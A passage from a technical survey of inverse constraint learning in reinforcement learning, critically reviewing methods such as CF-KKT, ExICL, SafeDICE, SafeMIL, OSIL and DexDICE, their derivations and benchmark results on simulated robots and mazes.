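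Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, wrote the KKT conditions for every demonstration into one optimisation problem and solved it for the parameters of the constraint. This approach, a form of inverse optimal control, needs no unsafe trajectories, and the expert needs to be only locally optimal. Suppose that legal roads run around both sides of a lake and the expert takes the northern one, which is two minutes slower. A learner that treats everything better than the expert's route as forbidden would wrongly rule out the southern road. The KKT conditions test the route only against small changes to it, so they don't rule out the southern road, but they can locate a constraint only where the expert's route reaches its boundary. Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025), in *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed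 Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, extended the approach to systems with random disturbances and incomplete observations.

CF-KKT replaces the known dynamics with a network $\hat f(s,a)$ that predicts the next state, and it can represent the constraint as a second network, $\hat c(s,a)$. Its KKT loss turns the conditions into penalties, averaged over expert transitions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KKT}}=\mathbb E_{E}\Big[\|\nabla\hat L\|^2+10\,\max\{\hat c,0\}^2+0.01\,(\lambda\hat c)^2+0.1\,|\hat c|\Big].$$

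$\hat L$ combines the reward, the learned constraint and the learned dynamics, and the size of its gradient measures how badly the gradient condition fails. The term with $\max\{\hat c,0\}$ penalises marking an expert transition as forbidden, and the term with $\lambda\hat c$ penalises a constraint that restricts the expert even when the expert is away from the limit. The final term, $|\hat c|$, stops the network from giving every expert transition a large negative value. It isn't a KKT condition, and including it amounts to assuming that experts operate close to the limit.

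Zhang and colleagues first applied the conditions to whole trajectories. Training produced infinite or undefined losses on two robots, and the reward collapsed on the other tasks. They therefore apply the conditions to one transition at a time, which loses the link between giving up reward now and collecting more later.

### Simulating something better

The KKT loss covers only expert transitions, so it provides little information about behaviour elsewhere. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) addressed this by running random control sequences in a simulator, keeping the trajectories that beat the demonstration, and requiring the constraint to forbid at least one state on each. CF-KKT does something similar with the learned model.

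1. Train $\hat f$ on the expert transitions, and train a value network $\hat V(s)$ to predict how much reward an expert goes on to collect from state $s$.
2. Sample windows of $H=24$ consecutive steps from the expert trajectories.
3. For each window, create 64 altered action sequences by adding random noise to the expert's actions and clipping the results to the permitted range.
4. Starting from the first state of the window, run the altered actions and the expert's own actions forward through $\hat f$.
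5. Score every rollout by its reward plus the value of the state in which it ends:

$$\hat J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H\,\hat V(s_H).$$

6. Keep the altered rollouts that score higher than the expert's actions, and train the constraint to reject them.

Running the expert's actions through the same model cancels errors that affect both rollouts equally. The value term $\hat V$ keeps the method from favouring a robot that lunges forward for 24 steps and then falls over. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a steady reward over a long episode, this term supplies about 79% of the score.

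If $\mathcal K$ is the set of kept rollouts, the counterfactual loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CF}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K}\max\Big\{m-\frac1H\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\hat c\big(s_h^{(k)},a_h^{(k)}\big),\,0\Big\}^2 ,$$

with a margin $m$ of 1 for robots and 2 for mazes. CF-KKT minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. The counterfactual loss raises the average of $\hat c$ along a rollout, although a single forbidden state would be enough to explain why the expert avoided it. If a rollout takes 20 harmless steps and then 4 forbidden ones, the loss pushes all 24 up equally hard. Only the KKT loss pushes back, and only around the expert's own transitions.

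### When a better return implies a violation

Zhang and colleagues prove that the selection rule is correct in an ideal case. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly, and that no trajectory that obeys the constraint earns more than the expert's. Let $V^\star(s)$ be the most reward that can be collected from $s$ over the remaining steps without a violation, with $V^\star(s)=-\infty$ if a violation is unavoidable. If $V^\star$ replaces $\hat V$ in the score, any altered rollout that scores higher than the expert's actions must break the constraint somewhere in its $H$ steps.

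To prove this, suppose that an altered rollout contains no violation. If $V^\star(s_H)=-\infty$, its score is $-\infty$, so it can't score higher than the expert. Otherwise, some safe continuation from $s_H$ earns $V^\star(s_H)$. Joining the rollout to that continuation gives a safe trajectory from the start of the window whose total reward equals the rollout's score. The expert's remaining trajectory earns at least as much, because otherwise replacing it with this one would improve on the optimum. A safe rollout therefore never scores higher than the expert.

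None of the assumptions holds exactly in practice. The lemma needs a globally optimal expert, while the KKT loss needs only a locally optimal one. The lake is not much of a problem, since 24 steps of noise will rarely carry a car onto another road. A more likely problem is an expert who is slightly inefficient everywhere, because every harmless improvement then counts as a violation. The experts in the maze experiments were like this, because they followed shortest paths on a grid with a simple tracking controller, which doesn't maximise a reward based on distance to the goal and control effort.

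The second assumption concerns the dynamics model $\hat f$, which was trained only on expert actions. On the robot tasks, actions range from −1 to 1, but the noise added to them has a standard deviation of 2. Whatever the expert's action was, more than 60% of the altered values are clipped to −1 or 1. The rollouts therefore start from expert states but use actions very different from the expert's.

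In the earlier example of a car too close to a tree to stop, the true $V^\star$ would be $-\infty$, so the exact rule would discard a rollout that ends there. But $\hat V$ is trained only on expert states, which include none like this, and it might assign a high value to a fast car. CF-KKT would then keep the rollout and learn to forbid the approach to the tree. The lemma doesn't justify this, but the result resembles the backward reachable tube described by Qadri and colleagues, so the error could be useful for the same car.

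The researchers tested the rule on five simulated robots by checking the kept rollouts against the true constraints, which were not used in training. The last two columns of the table give the share of rollouts that violate the constraints at the first and last predicted steps.

| Task | Forbidden | Rollouts with a violation | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | Speed above 0.5 | 100% | 87% | 81% |
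| BlockedAnt | Summed angular velocity of four joints above 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BlockedHopper | Foot-joint angle beyond 0.3 | 92% | 8% | 72% |
| HalfCheetah | Position below −3 | 95% | 0% | 83% |
| Walker, speed limit | Speed above 1 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

(The BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper rules differ from the ones that the survey by Liu and colleagues lists for this benchmark.)

These high rates refer to states that the model predicted, and the researchers didn't check whether the real robot would have reached them. In the HalfCheetah rollouts with a violation, about 22 of the 24 predicted states on average lie beyond the wall, although none do at the first step. Either those rollouts started right beside the wall or the model moved the robot too fast. On BlockedAnt, every rollout breaks the rule immediately, so the noise alone may cause the violations and the comparison of rewards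 may contribute little.

### Results on walls, mazes and robots

The simplest tests fixed the form of the constraint and left one number to estimate. In these tests, HalfCheetah and BlockedAnt each had a wall at −3. The KKT conditions, applied to a single expert trajectory for each task, gave estimates of −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for BlockedAnt. ICSDICE, restricted to the same form of constraint and given extra suboptimal data, gave −1.23 and −3.99 respectively. The KKT conditions also recovered the exact squared radius of a quadcopter's obstacle, 64, and gave 0.0484 instead of 0.04 for a swimming robot's.

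Zhang and colleagues link the BlockedAnt error to demonstrations that satisfied the optimality conditions less well. The optimisation must also permit every state the expert visited, so an estimate of −2.05 implies that this expert never went further back than that. It therefore never touched the wall, so the KKT conditions couldn't locate it. The other method's estimate of −3.99 was wrong by almost the same amount, but it permits unsafe positions, whereas −2.05 rules out safe ones.

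Under some regularity conditions, small changes in the dynamics model's weights provably cause only proportionally small changes in the recovered number. This result is local, so it doesn't cover a model that is badly wrong.

In the four mazes, CF-KKT had to learn the shape of the forbidden region as well. It received about 30,000 safe expert transitions per maze, and the other methods also received 7,000 suboptimal ones. The main measure was the overlap between the predicted and true regions, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an offline imitation method that the researchers adapted to produce a constraint. CF-KKT's lead over ICSDICE was largest on a disk-shaped obstacle, where it scored 0.815 and ICSDICE scored 0.428.

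For this comparison, each method marked the 15% of the map with its highest scores as forbidden. The overlap therefore measures whether a method ranks locations correctly, but not whether it can choose the right cutoff between forbidden and allowed locations. Fixing the share at 15% also limits the overlap score. If the true region covered 12% of the map, even a perfect ranking would reach only 0.8.

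A planner then used each learned map to find routes. With CF-KKT's maps, the agent spent between 4% and 9% of its time in the forbidden region, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE, and it reached the goal about as often. Even with the true map, this share reached 6% in one maze because the controller cut corners.

In the robot experiments, the constraint learner received only the expert transitions from the ICSDICE benchmark, while the other methods also received the suboptimal ones. The table shows how many of 1,000 time steps violated the constraint, averaged over 10 random seeds.

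| Task | ICSDICE | SMODICE | CF-KKT | Reduction from ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| BlockedAnt | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| BlockedHopper | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task, but it earned less reward on three of them. On the Walker, SMODICE had about half as many violations as CF-KKT but earned much less reward. The HalfCheetah result is weak evidence of an improvement, because the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. The constraints are hard, so 74 violations in 1,000 steps on the Walker is still a poor result.

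Zhang and colleagues trained the final policies on the full mixed log, not just the safe data, using the filtering procedure from the previous section. The constraint learner was trained without the suboptimal data, so the experiment shows that CF-KKT can infer a constraint without unsafe examples. How well a company with only safe data could train a policy remains untested. The filter would have almost nothing to remove from such a log, and the constraint would hardly affect a policy trained on it. The constraint would matter more to a planner that can choose new routes, as in the mazes.

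### What each loss contributes

The researchers also trained the constraint with each loss separately. They measured how well $\hat c$ ranked states using the AUC, the probability that a random forbidden state scores higher than a random permitted one (0.5 is chance). They then measured what share of the suboptimal log the constraint permitted.

With the counterfactual loss alone, the average AUC was 0.778, but the constraint permitted nothing on any task. With the KKT loss alone, the AUC was 0.564 and the constraint permitted too much on four of the five tasks. The full method had an AUC of 0.749 and always permitted less than the true share, by an average of 12 percentage points. The simulated rollouts thus show which behaviour is worse, and the expert data helps set the boundary.

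The full method's AUC was below average on BlockedAnt (0.616) and BlockedHopper (0.602), yet violations there fell by more than 80%. Part of that reduction may come from a constraint that discards unfamiliar transitions, whether or not they are unsafe. On the HalfCheetah, by contrast, the KKT loss alone gave an AUC of 0.976. In a side experiment, a learner with only the KKT loss had fewer violations than MECL, even though MECL could interact with the environment. But that experiment used the HalfCheetah, the only robot on which the KKT loss works well by itself.

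Doubling the rollout length to 48 steps increased violations on every task, for example from 54 to 80 on HalfCheetah. The loss weights vary between environments, and someone who doesn't know the true constraint has no obvious way to choose them. The method also needs accurate derivatives of the reward. Replacing the known reward with a network trained to predict its value raised violations on HalfCheetah to 133.5. Training the network to match the reward's derivatives as well brought them down to 51.1, but this requires knowing the true derivatives.

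### Checking constraints with a diffusion model

CF-KKT returns a single constraint even when many would fit. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ExICL, which returns a varied set of constraints and lets the user choose among them. Instead of running the policy in the environment, ExICL generates whole trajectories with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time.

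ExICL first trains the diffusion model on the whole log, expert and non-expert. To test a candidate cost $c$, it generates trajectories while nudging each denoising step towards more reward and less cost. The samples approximately follow the distribution

$$\tilde p(\tau)\ \propto\ p_\theta(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t\big[r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the diffusion model's distribution over logged trajectories and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. If the generated trajectories match the expert's, the candidate goes into the set. If not, ExICL makes the expert's behaviour more permissible and the generated behaviour less so. This is the gradient of Anwar and colleagues from the first section, with generated trajectories in the policy term. Testing a candidate requires only sampling, whereas the usual loop trains a policy each time. But because the nudges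 act on trajectories that are still partly noise, ExICL must also train the cost network on noisy trajectories.

After accepting a constraint, the algorithm searches for another, using an extra loss term that favours constraints unlike those already in the set. A separate coefficient controls how much each constraint forbids.

ExICL needs no interaction with the environment during training. Its diffusion model generates all the data for the policy term, although the paper describes that data as coming from a policy under the current constraint, which in an online method would mean running that policy. Zhao and colleagues use the environment only to evaluate the results.

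ExICL needs a mixed log. With no constraint, the formula above is the same as KL reweighting with $p_\theta$ in place of the log, so it gives the shares calculated in the previous section for the four routes. A diffusion model can join pieces of different trajectories, but if nothing like A or B appears in the log, the model has little basis for generating them. ExICL therefore does not solve the case of the fleet of careful drivers.

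In three mazes, ExICL reached the maximum reward with an average cost of at most 0.01, while ICSDICE's costs were 0.02, 1.20 and 0.14. On the HalfCheetah, ExICL collected a reward of 5,298 before any violation, compared with 2,315 for ICSDICE. ExICL also scored higher on the Walker, with 1,862 to ICSDICE's 1,587, and the two were about equal on BlockedAnt. These scores reflect the quality of the planner as well as the constraint, so they don't prove that ExICL's constraints were more accurate.

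The robot scores for ICSDICE that Zhao and colleagues took from the original paper conflict with the later rerun by Zhang and colleagues. The original costs are 0.04 on the HalfCheetah and 0.01 on both the Walker and BlockedAnt. In the rerun, ICSDICE broke the constraint on 8%, 17% and 8% of time steps respectively. If the original costs are shares of time steps, violations were 2 to 17 times as frequent in the rerun. If they are episode totals, which is how Zhao and colleagues define cost, the gap is far larger. CF-KKT's reductions are therefore relative to a version of ICSDICE that did much worse than its published results.

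The constraints in the set were more varied than those Zhao and colleagues got by adding noise to a learned constraint or by restarting from random weights. They measured variety by how much the predicted costs differed, but costs can differ without changing the rule. For example, a hard constraint forbids the same cell whether its cost is 1 or 5. The set also isn't guaranteed to be complete. With the full four-route log, six forbidden sets fit, and a user who receives three of them can't tell that three are missing. The intervals that Lazzati and colleagues construct for rewards do have this guarantee.

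The reliability of the test for accepting a constraint depends on the quality of the generated trajectories. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, found that diffusion planners sometimes produce trajectories that no agent could follow, mainly because of inaccurate guidance during sampling. In ExICL, such a trajectory could make a correct constraint fail the test.

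### Errors far from the data

Both methods use a model to describe behaviour that the log rarely or never shows, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that learned models are uncertain where data is scarce. According to *RENEW* (2026), a policy that plans in a model learned offline will exploit the transitions that the model gets wrong. Like the overestimated values in the first section, these errors can lead the learner to forbid harmless actions.

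CF-KKT generates many random rollouts and keeps those that appear better than the expert, which has a similar effect to training a policy in its model. Suppose that all 64 variations on a window are harmless and truly score 1 point below the expert, and that the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each variation then has a 2.3% chance of appearing better than the expert, and the chance that at least one does is 77%. Because the loss averages only over the kept rollouts, these mistakes count fully wherever there are no real violations to outweigh them.

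Requiring a rollout to win by at least 1 point would cut that 77% to about 0.2%, but the learner would then miss violations that gain less than a point. Another option is to train several dynamics models and keep only the rollouts that win in all of them. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) maintain a distribution over possible models because limited data can't single out one correct model. Agreement between models is reassuring only if their errors differ, and models trained on the same narrow data may make the same mistakes.

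*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) takes a similar approach to a related problem, using a group of models to simulate unsafe outcomes when the logs contain few or no violations. Its guarantee assumes that the true next state falls within the group's predictions for every state and action, which is hardest to justify for actions that don't appear in the logs.

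Researchers disagree about how far to trust such models. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns safety filters from logs, doesn't use its dynamics model to train the filter, because that would mean evaluating actions that the data doesn't support. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence from offline reinforcement learning. Policies did worse with a dynamics model saved early in training than with the fully trained one, which suggests that the full model had learned something general about the environment and could handle actions moderately far from the data. On one HalfCheetah dataset, policies using the early model sometimes did worse than those using no dynamics model. That dataset contained varied behaviour, however, and a model has less to generalise from when its log contains only experts who act alike.

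A learned model is most useful when the missing behaviour follows the same physics as the logged behaviour. A robot that pushes a little harder with one leg still obeys the same laws of motion, so a model has some basis for predicting the result. It has much less basis for simulating unsafe treatments in a hospital, where nobody can safely check the prediction. If the log shows only route C, a model trained on it cannot learn where cell b leads.

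## Using trajectories labelled safe, unsafe or preferred

The methods described so far infer a rule from the reward that an expert gave up, so the learner must know the reward and the expert must be close to optimal. Neither condition is necessary when a person reviews a trip and marks it safe or unsafe. The label is informative even if the trip was slow, clumsy or pointless.

### What a label settles

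The four routes use five cells, so before any evidence there are $2^5=32$ possible forbidden sets. Suppose a reviewer labels one trip on each route. Marking C safe leaves 16 sets. Marking A unsafe then removes only the sets that permit both a1 and a2, which leaves 12. Marking B unsafe leaves 6, and marking D safe leaves 3. The full log, with known rewards and an optimal expert, left 6 sets because the expert never takes D, so the log can't show whether d is permitted.

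Under a hard constraint, a safe label is far more informative than an unsafe one. A safe label shows that every step of the trajectory satisfied the constraint, while an unsafe label shows only that at least one step violated it. In an unsafe trajectory of 1,000 steps, any step could be a violation. This is a multiple-instance learning problem, in which labels apply to bags of items and a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item.

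Most logs contain few labels, often of only one kind. Jang, Kim and colleagues give two examples in *SafeDICE*: recordings from crashed cars and chatbot replies that users reported as toxic. Nobody has reviewed the rest of the log, which mixes good and bad behaviour. This problem is called learning from positive and unlabelled data, whichever class has the labels.

Treating every unlabelled trajectory as the opposite class can easily produce many wrong labels. Suppose that 120 of 200 trips are safe and a reviewer has marked 10 of those as safe. A classifier that treats the other 190 as unsafe will train on 110 safe trips with the wrong label.

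### Subtracting the unwanted behaviour

SafeDICE, from 2023, was the first of the methods in this section. Its learner has a few trajectories labelled as unwanted, which earn a high reward but break the constraint, and a large unlabelled log. It sees no rewards or costs. If a share $\alpha$ of the log is unwanted, the log's occupancy is a mixture of the preferred and unwanted behaviour, and rearranging the mixture gives the preferred part:

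$$\rho^O=(1-\alpha)\,\rho^{+}+\alpha\,\rho^{-}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho^{+}=\frac{\rho^O-\alpha\,\rho^{-}}{1-\alpha}.$$

The value of $\alpha$ is unknown, but $\rho^{+}$ can't be negative, so $\alpha$ can't exceed $\rho^O/\rho^{-}$ at any state-action pair. Jang and colleagues set $\hat\alpha$ to the smallest of these ratios, which is the largest share of unwanted behaviour the log could contain. The estimate is exact if the unwanted policy visits at least one pair that the preferred policy never visits.

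In the earlier four-route log, 10% of trips follow A, 10% follow B, 50% follow C and 30% follow D. If half of the labelled unsafe trips follow A and half follow B, the smallest ratio of log share to labelled share is $\hat\alpha=0.1/0.5=0.2$. Subtracting the unsafe part leaves 62.5% for C and 37.5% for D, which is correct. If 80% of the labelled trips follow A instead, $\hat\alpha$ falls to 0.125 and about 9% of the remaining trips still follow B. If all of them follow A, that figure is 11%. The labelled trips therefore need to contain each kind of violation in about the same proportions as the log. Accident records probably don't, because they rarely include minor violations.

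Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest ratio $\rho^{+}/\rho^{-}$ over all pairs. Jang and colleagues state that the estimated distribution differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The proof contains a sign error, replacing $1-\hat\alpha$ with $(1-\alpha)(1+\varepsilon)$ instead of $(1-\alpha)(1-\varepsilon)$. With the correct sign, the bound is $\varepsilon$, so the error still vanishes as the two behaviours separate.

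A more practical weakness is that $\hat\alpha$ is the smallest ratio estimated over the whole log. The estimates come from a classifier trained to distinguish labelled trajectories from the log, and one overconfident output is enough to push $\hat\alpha$ towards zero. The method then imitates the entire log, including the violations. After estimating $\hat\alpha$, SafeDICE follows the DICE derivation given earlier, with $\log(\rho^{+}/\rho^O)$ in place of the reward, and returns a policy rather than a constraint.

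Jang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks from a suite of simulated control problems and on two navigation tasks. It had lower costs than four baselines on all five, except that its worst 10% of cartpole runs had about the same cost as the baselines' worst 10%. Some cartpole starting positions made a violation unavoidable. The log came from exactly two policies, one trained to limit costs and one not, so the data matched the method's mixture assumption. Later tests on more varied logs gave worse results (see below).

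### From a label on a trip to a cost for each step

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, in *SafeMIL*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, learn an explicit cost from the same kind of data. They apply multiple-instance learning one level up, so a bag is a group of $K$ trajectories. The score of a bag is the average discounted cost of its trajectories,

$$S(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t),\qquad 0<\hat c<1,$$

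and training raises the probability that a bag of unwanted trajectories $B^-$ outscores a bag from the log $B^O$:

$$\min_{\hat c}\ -\log\frac{e^{S(B^-)}}{e^{S(B^-)}+e^{S(B^O)}} .$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores.

A single trajectory from the log may be as bad as a labelled one, so the method uses bags of trajectories. If a share $q$ of the log is preferred, a bag of $K$ trajectories contains at least one preferred trajectory with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. For $q=0.1$, that is 10% with one trajectory, 81% with 16 and almost 100% with 128. Burnwal and colleagues prove that the comparison is correct with the same probability, assuming all unwanted trajectories have about the same cost.

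This weakens considerably when trips of the same kind vary in cost. Suppose that preferred trips cost 0 on average and unwanted ones 10, both with a standard deviation of 5. With $q=0.1$, the average cost per trip differs by only 1 between the two kinds of bag. By a normal approximation, bags of 16 are ranked correctly about 70% of the time and bags of 128 about 93%. Large bags still help, but now because they average out noise.

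The loss yields costs for single steps without identifying the step that broke the rule, because it pushes $\hat c$ up at every step of the unwanted trajectories and down at every step of the logged ones. Ignoring discounting, the net push on a cell is proportional to its share of unwanted trips minus its share of all trips. With labelled trips split evenly between A and B, the push is $0.5-0.1=+0.4$ for a1, a2 and b, $-0.5$ for c and $-0.3$ for d. A starting cell that every trip uses gets no push.

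The same arithmetic produces false constraints. If 90% of the labelled trips and 30% of the log used a motorway, motorway driving acquires a cost even if the real offence was speeding. Labelled trips with speeding on other roads would help, as would safe trips on the motorway, but more labelled trips of the same sort would not.

SafeMIL uses the cost to weight each logged trajectory by $e^{-\text{total cost}/\beta}$ and then imitates the weighted log. The experiments used 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled trajectories on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three that involved navigating around hazards. SafeMIL was safer than every baseline, including SafeDICE, on the speed-limit tasks and one navigation task. It was competitive on the other two, though T-REX, a preference-based baseline, was safer on one of them. On the swimming robot, larger bags lowered the cost until it levelled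 off. Segments of one, five or ten steps worked about equally well. Since single steps were enough, this fits the explanation above that the method relies on averages.

The paper's main result is a median performance 3.7 times better than the best baseline's. Its cost measure subtracts the cost of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so ratios between the resulting values can mislead. For example, if the reference cost is 20, total costs of 22 and 27.4 become 2 and 7.4, which differ by a factor of 3.7.

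In a second paper, *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) take a different route to the policy. They object that SafeDICE divides trajectories into low-cost and high-cost ones, whereas costs in real logs cover the whole range. OSIL compares trajectories in pairs, one labelled and one from the log, and learns to assign the labelled one the higher total cost. Some of these comparisons are wrong, since the logged trajectory may be the worse of the two, but most are right on average. A second loss gives steps from the same short segment similar internal representations, so neighbouring steps tend to get similar costs.

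OSIL then trains a value function $Q_c(s,a)$ for the total future cost of an action, and fits the policy by minimising

$$-\mathbb E_{\rho^O}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the safety penalty. The first term trains the policy to imitate the log, as a substitute for maximising the unknown reward. Burnwal and colleagues justify this by showing that the policy's reward is at least the logged policy's reward minus a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. The main limitation they name is that this bound is useful only if the logged policy earns a high reward.

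The weight $\alpha$ adapts during training. If the policy's first actions have a cost 1 higher than the logged ones, $\alpha$ rises to 2.7 times its base value, and if their cost is 1 lower, $\alpha$ falls to 0.37 times that value. The loss includes no budget, so OSIL lowers the cost without enforcing a particular limit.

On the same six tasks, OSIL's aggregate safety was almost 2.8 times better than the best baseline's, and it came close to a method trained with the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE did about as well as plain imitation of the log on most tasks. Removing the loss on neighbouring steps raised the cost without much effect on reward. Results on one navigation task worsened gradually as the number of labelled trajectories fell from 50 to 5. OSIL's baselines didn't include SafeMIL, and the two papers scale costs differently, so the 2.8 and 3.7 figures can't be used to rank the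 two methods.

### Ranked groups and margins

Reviewers can often give more detail than "unsafe", for example by sorting trips into clean, careless and dangerous. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer constraints from such ranked groups, and the survey by Liu and colleagues lists their method among those suited to data that covers only part of the environment.

A preference likelihood scores pairs of trajectories from different groups. If $\tau_i$ belongs to a safer group than $\tau_j$, and $C(\tau)$ is the total learned cost, one common form is

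$$\ell_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(\tau_j)-C(\tau_i)-m_{ij})}} .$$

Training maximises these scores. This likelihood suits offline work because it compares only trajectories already in the log. The sum $Z$ from the first section doesn't appear, so there is no policy term to estimate.

The margin $m_{ij}$ makes the cost reflect severity. Without it, the dangerous trip only needs a somewhat higher cost than the clean one. Once the gap is 2, the score is already 0.88 and training does little to widen the gap further. With a margin of 4, the same gap scores 0.12, so training keeps widening it. Setting the margin to 2 between neighbouring groups and 4 between the outer ones therefore spaces out the groups' costs. OSIL's comparisons have the same form but no margin. Adding one would be risky because an unlabelled trip may be as bad as the labelled one.

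Sorting is also cheap. Three groups of 20 trajectories yield 1,200 pairs from 60 judgements, although the pairs are far from independent.

However, rankings determine only differences in cost. If all trips last 100 steps, adding 0.1 to the cost of every step adds 10 to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. A hard constraint requires a fixed zero point for cost, so the reviewer must also label some trips as fully safe. If trips differ in length, the learner may also treat length itself as a sign of danger.

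### Separate experts for safety and performance

Cautious drivers and fast drivers are common, but an expert who is both safe and fast can be hard to find. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two sets of demonstrations, a safe set that may be slow and a high-performing set that may break the rules. It also uses transitions from a larger unlabelled log, and the learner receives no rewards or costs.

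DexDICE looks for the occupancy distribution closest to the high-performing expert's that stays within the support of the safe expert's:

$$\min_\rho\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho^{P})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{supp}(\rho)\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(\rho^{S})\ \text{and the flow equation}.$$

This support constraint limits where the policy can go but not how often it goes there. Earlier methods instead penalised distance from the safe expert's distribution, which makes the policy also copy the safe expert's slowness. Suppose the safe expert takes C on 10% of trips and D on 90%, while the fast expert takes A on 50%, B on 20%, C on 28% and D on 2%. The support constraint rules out A and B and keeps the fast expert's ratio of C to D, so the policy takes C on 93% of trips and earns an average reward of 6.87. Matching both distributions with equal weight gives 55% C and an average reward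 of 6.11.

The two experts' behaviour must overlap. If the safe expert only took D and the fast expert never did, every permitted policy would be infinitely far from the fast expert, and the problem would have no useful solution.

To estimate the safe support, Seo and colleagues train a classifier to separate the safe demonstrations from the whole log. If its output is $h$, then $h/(1-h)$ estimates the ratio $\rho^S/\rho^O$. The ratio they would really like compares safe with unsafe behaviour $\rho^N$, for which nobody has examples. But if the log is a mixture with a safe share $\eta$, then

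$$\frac{\rho^N}{\rho^S}=\frac{1}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\rho^O}{\rho^S}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The right side increases with $\rho^O/\rho^S$ for any $\eta$, so both ratios rank state-action pairs in the same order and the learner doesn't have to estimate $\eta$, which is difficult. This assumes that safe behaviour in the log resembles the safe demonstrations. If the demonstrations come only from slow drivers, fast but safe driving ends up in $\rho^N$.

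DexDICE sets the ranking's cutoff through $\kappa$, the share of safe demonstration pairs the user is willing to reject. With $\kappa=0.01$ and 10,000 safe pairs, it excludes roughly the 100 with the lowest ratios, along with every logged pair with a ratio below the cutoff. A second classifier estimates $\rho^P/\rho^O$, whose logarithm replaces the reward in the DICE derivation. A factor of $e^{\lambda}$ multiplies the weights of pairs inside the estimated support, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the support constraint. At $\lambda=5$ this factor is about 148, so pairs outside the support keep a small weight.

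#### Results on 38 tasks and one robot

The main experiment used 38 simulated tasks, with 10 safe and 10 high-performing trajectories for each and the full dataset as the unlabelled log. A trajectory counted as safe if its total cost stayed below a limit of 20, 40 or 80. It counted as high-performing if its return was higher than that of 90% of the safe trajectories. DexDICE used $\kappa=0.01$ throughout.

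| Method | Within cost limit | Best safe method | Average return in the three task families |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 of 38 | 19 | 0.37, 0.59, 0.50 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 of 38 | 9 | 0.27, 0.46, 0.33 |
| TraC with inferred labels | 29 of 38 | 9 | 0.19, 0.35, 0.23 |
| Imitating the high performers | 5 of 38 | 1 | 0.46, 0.57, 0.76 |

Methods within one standard error of the best count as tied with it. DemoDICE-S replaces the support constraint with a penalty for departing from the safe expert's distribution. It met the cost limit on one more task than DexDICE but earned less reward in every family, so the support constraint improved reward rather than safety. TraC is an offline safe learning method that normally uses true rewards and costs, but here it received labels inferred by DexDICE's classifiers.

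In further tests on six tasks, DexDICE performed poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations or when only 5% of the high-performing demonstrations were safe. The unlabelled log was important for estimating the support. On one navigation task, DexDICE's cost was 0.27 times the limit, while four replacement estimators that used only the safe demonstrations gave costs between 2.8 and 4.8 times the limit. The replacements also earned much more reward because they blocked much less.

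Seo and colleagues then trained a wheeled robot to drive around two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 joystick runs, including 10 deliberately aggressive and 10 deliberately cautious ones. DexDICE reached the goal in all 10 trials without coming too close to an obstacle, taking 16.9 seconds on average, although so few trials can't rule out occasional failures. Imitating only the cautious runs took 36.0 seconds, succeeded 8 times and left the robot too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. Imitating safe driving is evidently not enough to keep the robot safe, because small errors carry it into positions that the operator never demonstrated. A version of DemoDICE that used the whole log took 15.9 seconds, succeeded 8 times and was too close 0.7% of the time.

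An appendix compares DexDICE with methods that need other information. ICSDICE, which received true rewards and the safe demonstrations, had the highest average return but stayed within the cost limit on only 16 of the 38 tasks. SafeDICE stayed within it on 18. DexDICE did so on 36, but its $\kappa$ was chosen separately for each task using the test results. The fair figure for comparison is 31, from the main experiment.

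Even so, the test is poorly suited to ICSDICE, which needs a near-optimal expert and a hard constraint. The expert data consisted of randomly chosen safe trajectories, only about a tenth of them high-performing, and the limit permitted some cost. ICSDICE's failure with soft constraints, described earlier, probably explains some of the violations.

### How far the safety guarantee reaches

Seo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy confined to the estimated support never enters the unsafe region. The theorem requires

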